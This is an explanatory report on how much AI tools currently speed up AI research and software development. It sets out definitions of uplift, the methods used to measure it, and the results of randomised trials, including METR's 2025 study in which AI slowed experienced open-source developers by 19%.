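# How much AI systems speed up AI research and development today

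## What "speeding up AI research" can mean, and how it is measured

AI companies and university groups use AI to help build better AI systems. It writes and debugs code, launches experiments, sorts results and drafts papers. The leading companies already do this with their own best models, often before the public can use them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop with company researchers, academics and government staff.

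Researchers disagree about how much AI tools speed up research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. By contrast, *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) says that workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive. The results differ partly because the tools improved between studies and because people judge their own speed badly. But much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different quantities and call them all "speedup" or "productivity".

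Uplift is the general term for the factor by which access to AI multiplies what a person or group gets done. An uplift of 1x means no effect, and 2x means twice as much gets done. Speedup on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a task that takes 80% less time has a speedup of 5x, and one that takes 19% longer has a speedup of about 0.84x.

### The work of an AI laboratory

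In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different filter on the training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code, trains a small model with each filter, finds that a bug explains the first result, fixes it and runs the comparison again. The team then decides whether the gain justifies a larger test. Ideas are vital but seem to take up little of a project's time. Coding and debugging take much more, even for senior people who also plan and manage.

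Companies often split the work between research scientists and research engineers. According to Toner and colleagues, scientists choose questions, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide who gets computing power, while engineers write the code, watch running experiments for crashes, hunt for bugs and assemble data. Both read other people's work and explain their own. Engineers also review one another's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

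Computing power, or "compute", is scarce even at rich companies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month in which one big training run takes most of a company's chips and the research teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week and does miniature test runs in between. Ideas are tested first at the smallest scale, and only those that do well reach the big run. A researcher who writes an experiment in a tenth of the usual time may still have to wait for chips to run it on.

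### From autocomplete to agents

The first AI tool that many programmers adopted was autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next line or few lines as a programmer typed. By 2023 many programmers also used chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A programmer would describe a problem in ordinary words, get back code or an explanation, and paste the code into the project by hand. If the code failed, the programmer would paste the error message back into the chat.

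Coding agents took over that carrying back and forth. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex opens the project's files, edits them, runs the code, reads the errors and tries again, while a person supervises more or less closely. METR saw open-source developers use such agents increasingly throughout 2025.

In 2026, agents could work for hours on a single task. That April, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing software. The agents completed some tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. People had also begun to run several agents at once. METR (2026) calculated that one member of its technical staff ran more than two at a time, on average, in January 2026.

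These changes made the effect harder to measure by timing tasks. Someone using autocomplete works on the task until it is finished, but someone using an agent may spend ten minutes giving instructions, work on something else for two hours, and then check the result. It is unclear whether that task took ten minutes or more than two hours.

### Four quantities

The narrowest measure is the speedup on one task, which is the time the task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. An engineer who traces a fault in 5 minutes with AI instead of 15 without it has a speedup of 3x on that fault.

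One person's uplift covers everything they do, including meetings, reading and waiting. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates a version of this called researcher uplift, the factor by which all of a researcher's activities would have to speed up to match the effect of AI. Kwa warns that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

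An organisation's output depends on how its people's work fits together. Ten engineers who each write code twice as fast will not double a laboratory's output if the same two colleagues must review every change. But one person working with AI can also supply many others. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading company reported using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone. An organisation's output also grows when it hires, so a company that produces twice as much code as last year may not have gained anything from AI.

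The broadest measure is the AI progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI systems improve than they would if the people building them had no AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would bring the same progress as one week with it. By "without AI", they mean without AI systems newer than 2024. They also rule out any large increase in compute and count only progress in software, which Epoch AI defines as reaching the same capability with less compute.

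Anthropic's safety policy contains a broader test. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company checks whether overall capabilities are progressing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Overall progress includes gains from more compute, so the two definitions can give different numbers for the same laboratory. Suppose that better software and more compute each account for half of a year's improvement. If AI doubles the pace of software progress and leaves compute unchanged, the software multiplier is 2, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast.

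One of these quantities can be large while the next is small. In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a future AI that outperforms the best human coders would make coding about a hundred times faster but software progress only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret the results.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

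Even one person's speedup from AI has more than one correct value, because people choose different tasks when AI changes how long tasks take. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures. Old-task uplift is how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before they had it. New-task uplift is how much longer the tasks they now choose would take without AI. Value uplift compares the value of a person's total work with and without AI, assuming they choose the best mix of tasks in each case.

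Suppose an engineer works 8 hours a day writing documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Under that rule, code with no documents is worth nothing, and doubling both doubles the value. The engineer does best with 4 of each, for a value of 4.

If AI makes writing pull requests four times faster, at 15 minutes each, but doesn't speed up writing documents, the best plan under this value rule is still to split the day equally between the two. This yields 4 documents and 16 pull requests.

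| The day's work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| New mix: 4 documents, 16 pull requests | 20 | 8 | 8 |

Old-task uplift is 8 hours divided by 5, or 1.6x. New-task uplift is 20 divided by 8, or 2.5x. The value of the day rose from 4 to 8, so value uplift is 2x. All three figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool.

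Value uplift must lie between old-task uplift and new-task uplift, provided the engineer always picks the most valuable mix of tasks available. With AI, the old mix takes 5 hours, so in an 8-hour day the engineer could do 1.6 times as much of it, worth 1.6 times as much. The mix the engineer picks must be worth at least that, so value uplift cannot be lower than old-task uplift. Without AI, the new mix would take 20 hours, so an 8-hour day would produce two-fifths of it, worth 3.2. The engineer chose the old mix instead, worth 4, because it was at least as valuable. The new day's value of 8 is 2.5 times 3.2, so it can be at most 2.5 times the old day's value, and value uplift cannot exceed new-task uplift.

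Cunningham and Whitfill prove the general case for any number of tasks. They assume that increasing every task by the same proportion raises value by that proportion, and that people choose the mix of tasks that maximises value. The same inequalities are an old result in economics, where they describe how shoppers respond when some prices fall.

The gaps between the measures widen as AI gets faster. If AI speeds up pull requests by a factor *s* in this example, old-task uplift is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), value uplift is √*s* and new-task uplift is (1 + *s*)/2. At *s* = 5, a case METR works through, these are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. At *s* = 100 they would be 1.98x, 10x and 50.5x. New-task uplift has no upper limit, but old-task uplift can't exceed 2x here because half of the old day went on documents, which AI does not help with.

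In practice, this order does not always hold. METR points out that people divide their time according to the speedup they believe they get, which may be wrong. A programmer who overrates AI's help with debugging may spend more hours on it even though AI slows it down, and new-task uplift could then fall below old-task uplift. People also spend time learning tools that will help them only later, and employees do not always try to maximise the value of their work. There is also no standard way to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

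That last difficulty affects published estimates. Two Anthropic researchers, Tamkin and McCrory, calculated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks in a US catalogue of occupations, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR argues that the 17% estimate is probably too high, even though the catalogue describes work as it was before AI, which makes the result resemble an old-task measure and should make it low. The 80% saving comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude, while each catalogue entry covers a broad group of tasks, such as preparing "reports, memos, letters", so a fivefold speedup on the memos someone gives Claude does not apply to every memo that person used to write.

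### Cadillac tasks

METR's researchers use the name "Cadillac tasks" for things that people do only because AI has greatly reduced the effort involved. *Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who began building small apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each would once have taken him months and now takes minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be wrong to conclude from this that his productivity soared. He had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the effort.

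A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a measurement. A researcher spends 7 hours on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and 1 hour getting an agent to build a data dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. New-task uplift is 47 hours divided by 8, or 5.9x. If the dashboard is worth as much as 1.5 hours of ordinary work, value uplift is 8.5 hours divided by 8, or 1.06x.

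The researcher's choices show only that the dashboard was worth more than 1 hour of work and less than 40. If it was worth 35, AI has delivered something valuable that would have taken slightly too long to be worth building without it, and the high figure is not far wrong. Someone has to judge the value of the result, because it can't be determined from a record of the work done.

There is a little evidence on how common such tasks are. METR staff reviewed eight pull requests that one of them had made with AI, and counted three and a half as work that person would not otherwise have done. That work made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. This is a tiny sample, but if the share is similar elsewhere, estimates based on new tasks should be reduced substantially.

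### How researchers measure the effect

Five kinds of study supply most of the evidence.

| Design | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Time or output on a set of tasks, with and without AI | The people and tasks that gain most from AI may stay out of the trial |
| Repository data | Amount of code or other output before and after people adopt AI | Volume is a poor guide to value, and adopters differ from other people |
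| Survey | The effect that people believe AI has on their work | People have to imagine their work without AI, and often misjudge it |
| Transcript analysis | Estimated human time for work in logged AI sessions, compared with the time people spent | The logs omit work done without AI and include Cadillac tasks |
| Capability trend | How fast successive AI models improve | Compute, staff and money affect the pace too |

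In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the AI. This gives more direct evidence of cause than any other design on the list. Trials usually report a confidence interval, which is a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, a stated share of these ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. The interval for the 19% slowdown was 2% to 39%.

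Trials have become harder to run as people have come to depend on AI. When METR repeated its experiment in late 2025, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. A trial also covers only the tasks that its participants bring. METR suspects that these fall somewhere between old and new tasks, so its results do not exactly match any of the three measures of uplift. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants' skill varies between trials, which makes it hard to follow a trend over the years.

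Repository data come from the systems in which programmers store and share code. They cover huge numbers of people at low cost and record work people did for their own reasons. However, it is hard to convert the volume of code into time saved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had AI models estimate how long an unassisted engineer would have needed to produce a given body of code. It treats the estimate as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

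Surveys are the cheapest of the five designs, and the only one that lets researchers easily ask about value directly. Answers depend heavily on the wording. Asking how long last month's tasks would have taken without AI invites a new-task answer. METR has tried asking how long people would have needed to deliver equally *valuable* work without AI, which is closer to what a laboratory wants to know but harder to answer. Respondents can also be wrong about the effect of AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the help they got from AI by about 40 percentage points on average.

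Transcript analysis estimates uplift from the logs that coding agents keep. METR tried the method on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff. It measured the time people spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed something. An AI model then used a summary of each session to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts by hand. Dividing that estimate by the time people spent gives, in effect, a new-task uplift for the part of the day spent with the agent. METR regards this as a soft upper bound on a person's real uplift, because the logs are full of tasks that suit AI, including some Cadillac tasks, and because the imagined engineer is a generalist who would be slower than the specialist who did the work. The model's time estimates are also rough, typically within a factor of two or three of what people guessed for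 the same sessions.

Estimating the AI progress multiplier from any of these designs requires further assumptions about how code or hours turn into better models. Another approach starts with trends in the capabilities of the models themselves. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains, analysts fit a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and find where it crosses 50%. The tasks are tidier than real work because a computer must be able to score them. Analysts can also track a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

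If the trend steepens, the reason may be AI help or a bigger budget for chips, and the analyst has to separate the two. The estimated acceleration also depends on how the analyst uses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data that few outsiders see, but its estimates still ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

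## Randomised trials that found speedups

The early belief that AI makes programmers much faster rested largely on one experiment. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that freelancers finished a programming task 55.8% faster with GitHub Copilot. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of work on AI-assisted programming, this became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers. Later trials that used more realistic work mostly found smaller gains, and nearly all tested autocomplete or chat assistants, not coding agents.

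### One small task in 2022

The experiment ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers, three of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork. They randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else they liked, including web search.

Every participant had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a browser-style request and returned the right file or error code. Their time was measured from when they received the starter code until their program first passed all twelve automatic tests. Participants earned more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

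Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so "55.8% faster" means 55.8% less time, a speedup of about 2.3x. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.3x to 9x. The interval is wide because only about 35 people in each group finished, and their times varied widely. Leaving out those who never finished also weakens the comparison a little, since the people who gave up may have differed between the groups.

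The task suited Copilot unusually well. It was short, came with a complete specification, and did not require understanding an existing program. Copilot was also trained on public code that probably contained many similar servers. The researchers did not assess code quality beyond the twelve tests.

ANZ Bank ran a similar six-week experiment in which about 100 of its staff solved algorithmic exercises in Python. They were 42.3% faster with Copilot, according to a summary in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). The tasks were again fixed exercises rather than the bank's daily work.

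### A larger task at Google

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google software engineers, run in June and July 2024. Half of them could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a box for requesting changes in plain English.

The researchers based their task on Peng and colleagues' exercise but made it more like work at a company. Each engineer received ten unfamiliar files with 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logged messages to Google's internal storage. This required searching the company's code, editing several files, and updating and running tests.

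Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI tools, AI cut the time by an estimated 21%, a speedup of 1.27x. The interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial does not rule out a small slowdown. The unadjusted difference had a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if AI had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With the adjustments, the p-value rose to 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence favours a modest speedup of uncertain size.

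Paradis and colleagues think their estimate is lower than the Upwork one mainly because freelancers probably vary more in skill than Google's engineers. The two studies also used different tasks and tools, so their results cannot show which difference mattered most.

### Three companies and a count of pull requests

The largest body of trial evidence comes from developers' ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments that three companies ran on their own developers. Microsoft randomly offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers from September 2022. Accenture randomly offered it to about three-fifths of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers to use it, in random order over a few weeks in autumn 2023. The main outcome was the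 number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

Across the three companies, using Copilot raised that number by 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates are much less certain:

| Company | Rise in completed pull requests among users | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% | −30% to 138% |

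The estimate is imprecise even with thousands of developers because output varies so much from week to week. In most weeks, a typical developer completed no pull requests. Accenture also abandoned a second experiment after it laid off 42% of the participants. The rough estimate from that experiment is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a margin of error wide enough to include a sizeable rise. Including it lowers the combined estimate from a 26% rise to a 21% rise.

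The companies could randomise only the offer of Copilot, not its use. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers offered it signed up in the first two weeks, rising to 42.5% after two reminder emails the following February. Comparing users with non-users would bring back a selection effect, because the people who sign up may be busier or keener than the rest.

Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who was not, then scaled up the difference to account for people who ignored the offer. Suppose the offer raises average output by 4%, and 40% of those who receive it use the tool. If the offer has no effect on the other 60%, the users' output must rise by an average of 10%.

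The effect of being offered Copilot was much smaller than the estimated effect of using it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, while the matching estimate for users was 22%. This implies that Copilot use averaged only about 18 percentage points higher in the group with the offer. Across Microsoft and Accenture, the offer raised pull requests by 4.7%, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. A manager deciding in 2022 whether to hand out licences should have expected a gain of roughly that size. The estimate for users is more relevant to a workforce that already uses AI every day, although strictly it applies only to people who started using Copilot because of the offer.

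Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without using the randomisation, by tracking how output changed as people adopted it. This gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, far below the experimental estimate, and 53% at Accenture, far above it. Selection can apparently bias an estimate in either direction.

The companies had only indirect measures of quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among Copilot users. At Accenture, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn source code into a working program) fell by 17%. Developers there also ran many more builds, perhaps because they accepted a suggestion first and checked afterwards whether it worked.

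### Why the three numbers differ

Some of the disagreement is only arithmetic, because two of the figures are savings in time and the third is a rise in output. The results look more alike on a common scale:

| Trial | What it measured | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time on one small task | 2.26x | 1.27x to 9.1x |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time on one larger task | 1.27x | 0.97x to 1.67x |
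| Cui and colleagues, users | Pull requests per week | 1.26x | 1.06x to 1.46x |
| Cui and colleagues, everyone offered Copilot | Pull requests per week, two companies | 1.05x | 0.98x to 1.12x |

The small task consisted almost entirely of writing new code, which is only part of a developer's week. If a developer spends 40% of the week on code that Copilot speeds up by 2.26x, and the rest on meetings, reviews and design that it doesn't speed up, the same work would take 78% of a week, for an overall speedup of 1.29x. The Upwork result and the field experiments could therefore both be correct for the same tool.

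Pull request counts can overstate gains in output, because developers may split their work into smaller pieces and extra pull requests may add proportionally less value, as in the earlier example of the engineer who also writes documents. The counts also leave out time spent helping colleagues. Timing a fixed task avoids these problems, but the result depends on which task the researchers chose and leaves out new work that people take on because AI has made it easier.

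These are only three of the many measures in use. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different productivity measures, with a typical study using five. None of the three trials set out to study AI researchers, who also spend time waiting for experiments and interpreting them.

### Do beginners gain more?

Several trials suggest that less experienced developers benefit most from AI, but the evidence is weak. In the Upwork trial, each extra year of experience reduced the time Copilot saved by about 8 minutes (p = 0.063). People who coded for more hours a day and those aged 25 to 44 also gained more, so inexperience alone does not explain who benefited. At ANZ Bank, developers who were less proficient in Python gained most.

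Microsoft's experiment allows the most detailed comparison:

| Group at Microsoft | Rise in pull requests | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter / longer time at the company | 39% / 13% | 0.21 |
| Junior / senior position | 40% / 7% | 0.13 |
| Lower / higher output before the trial | 33% / 24% | 0.65 |

All three comparisons point in the same direction, but chance could easily have produced any of them. The differences are clearer in the effect of being offered Copilot, whether or not staff used it. The offer raised pull requests by 15% among newer staff and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving staff (p below 0.01). However, newer staff were more likely to start using Copilot and to keep using it, so this result doesn't show that the tool helped each newer user more than each longer-serving one.

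In Google's trial, by contrast, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the p-value was 0.706, which is no evidence of a difference. Paradis and colleagues suggest that their harder task required people to check and correct the AI's code, which would favour experienced engineers, but the trial was too small to test this.

### Speed now, maintenance later

A developer can finish sooner by writing code that is harder for others to work on. Borg and colleagues tested whether AI use had this effect in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, 75 new people each received one of those solutions at random and extended it without AI.

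The second group found the AI-assisted code neither easier nor harder to work with. Their completion times and the quality of the code they produced did not differ significantly. Any advantage from the earlier use of AI was small and very uncertain. This is mildly reassuring about the tools of the time, but one follow-up task in a small application is weak evidence about code that a team has to maintain for years.

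The often-quoted finding from this experiment, that AI users finished the first phase in 30.7% less time, does not come from a randomised comparison. The researchers put people who preferred working with AI in the AI group and drew the other group from the remaining volunteers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their speed.

### Speed and learning

Using AI may also affect what developers learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps programs do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could produce complete solutions when asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

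The AI assistant did not make people significantly faster (p = 0.391), and those who had it scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more. The time result may slightly understate how much the AI helped, because four of the 26 people without it hit the 35-minute limit before finishing, while everyone with it finished.

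Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how participants spent their time. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The four who simply had it write the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged only 39% on the quiz. Seven others asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people as much as their use of AI.

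Small changes to the task affected whether AI sped people up. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, but partly because those without AI were struggling with basic Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study and found no significant speedup. In two earlier pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

### Trials with coding agents

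No large randomised trial of current coding agents appears to have been published. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of Claude Code users, describes the earlier productivity literature as being about autocomplete and chat. One obstacle to new trials is developers' reluctance to work without AI, which METR encountered.

The newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a small experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI compared an agent with Copilot, an older autocomplete tool. They recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. Each person worked on some tasks with Copilot and others with the agent OpenHands, in random order. Participants solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). Among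 people who solved a task, the agent also roughly halved the time they spent actively working on it. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures the agent's advantage over Copilot rather than the total effect of AI.

Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a far larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which took place over one day in August 2026 with employees of an Indian IT services company. They randomised 6,806 people and expected about 5,000 to attend. They assigned 849 to work without AI, 2,977 to use Copilot with Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 2,980 to use Copilot with a choice of Haiku or the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. The company removed everyone's existing access to AI tools beforehand.

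Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks, and hidden tests graded their code. The trial therefore measured how much working code people produce in a fixed time. Half the tasks came with exact specifications. For the others, participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with someone non-technical, which is closer to how many real projects begin.

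No results appear to be public yet. The eventual results may understate how much AI can help with everyday programming, because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model had solved on its first attempt.

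## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's best-known experiment. The researchers asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software they already worked on, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

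Developers in the 2025 trial had more capable tools than developers in most of the trials that found speedups, so weaker AI is unlikely to explain the different result. However, the earlier trials mostly timed set exercises or counted pull requests, whereas Becker and colleagues timed real tasks that developers had described before they knew whether they could use AI.

### The developers and their projects

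METR recruited active contributors to popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It found them through its professional networks, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the 16 developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. They included the main compiler for the Haskell programming language and several libraries that AI researchers use, such as scikit-learn and Hugging Face's transformers. At least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine learning or language-processing projects.

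### How the trial worked

Each task went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work the project needed, and split large jobs into pieces of about two hours or less.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and how long it would take without it.
3. METR assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed" with a simulated coin flip.
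4. The developer worked through the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen.
5. The developer submitted the result as a pull request, usually for a colleague to review, and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
6. The developer reported the hours of active work before and after the review, leaving out time spent waiting for the reviewer.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent. It also held a half-hour call to train them to use the agent. They mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. When AI was not allowed, they could still use ordinary web search.

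Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI tasks took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that the AI tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed:

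log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty. Developers made the forecast before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have affected it. The logarithms make the effect proportional, so tasks with the same forecast take e^β times as long with AI. The 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is 1.19. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%.

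### The result and the forecasts

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. It told them about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and paid them more for accurate answers. Their average forecasts were further from the truth than the developers' own:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|
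| Economists, in advance | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers, before each task | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

By METR's estimates, AI slowed down about three-quarters of the developers and sped up the rest.

On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was similar whether time was measured by the length of the recordings (25%) or by the developers' own reports (24%). It also persisted under different assumptions about the 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial. When Becker and colleagues added a hypothetical hour of corrections to each unreviewed AI task and none to the unreviewed tasks without AI, the slowdown was 23%. When they did the reverse, it was 14%.

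### Where the time went

To find out how developers spent their time, METR had people label the activities in 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of all hours worked. These activities included writing code, testing it, prompting an AI and waiting for an answer. After the researchers removed faulty recordings, cases of cheating and recordings that did not match the reported times, 74 tasks remained.

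With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. At those rates, a task that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without would include about 15 minutes of reviewing, cleaning up and waiting.

Developers were also idle for longer with AI. In *Not So Fast*, an independent analysis of the trial, Newman (2025) suggests that waiting for AI may make people lose concentration. One developer reported spending the waiting time on Twitter.

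The recordings give only a partial account of the slowdown, because the labellers started with the shorter ones. According to Newman, many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set.

### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. The trial was too small to compare groups of tasks or developers reliably, so they treat even the five likely causes as tentative.

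**Familiarity with the work.** In the second half of the trial, developers rated how much experience they had with each type of task and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks and on those that needed little reference material. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate. The interviews fit this pattern. One developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours, though the trial gives good reason to distrust such personal estimates. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, did not see how an agent could do better there.

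A made-up example shows why familiarity could matter so much. Suppose it takes anyone 30 minutes to prompt an AI and check its work. A newcomer who would need three hours for a task without AI might save an hour of reading and finish 30 minutes sooner. An expert who would need one hour might save 15 minutes of typing and finish 15 minutes later.

The size and complexity of the projects may also have contributed to the slowdown. Developers described AI making strange changes to unrelated parts of the code, and one blamed the size of the file. This agrees with other research on how AI performs in complex environments, but the evidence is weaker than for developers' familiarity with the projects because the trial did not directly compare large projects with small ones.

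AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects may help explain the slowdown. Long-standing contributors know things that nobody has written down, such as which odd-looking line keeps an old version working. They said that AI often behaved like a new contributor and put changes in the wrong place. The evidence for this explanation comes from interviews, and the trial could not separate its effect from that of the developers' familiarity with their projects.

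Unreliable AI output may have contributed to the slowdown. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. The trial didn't include a more reliable AI for comparison, so it can't show how much of the slowdown unreliable output caused.

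High project standards increased the time lost to unreliable AI output. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a follow-up in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 of the trial's tasks on its own. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Even the four that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

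METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each of the agent's drafts. The original developers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so by these figures, starting from a draft could still have saved time. But the estimates were rough, and the reviewers made them with the finished human solution in front of them, which a developer starting from an AI draft would not have. The follow-up better explains why AI code needed so much work than why tasks took longer overall.

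**Over-optimism.** Developers were free not to use AI, and those who wanted to work quickly would have stopped using it if they had known it slowed them down. They may have kept using it because they believed it saved time. The forecasts and exit survey are good evidence that they were too optimistic, but it is less certain that this is why they kept using AI. They may also have liked it for other reasons, since some said it made the work less effortful and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

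### The perception gap

METR asked developers how much time they thought AI would save them, and later how much they thought it had saved. Their forecasts for individual tasks predicted an average saving of 24%. An exit survey then asked each developer how AI had changed the time they took, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The average answer, weighted by the number of tasks each person completed, was equivalent to a 20% saving. Developers therefore believed that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 80 minutes with it, when it actually took about 119.

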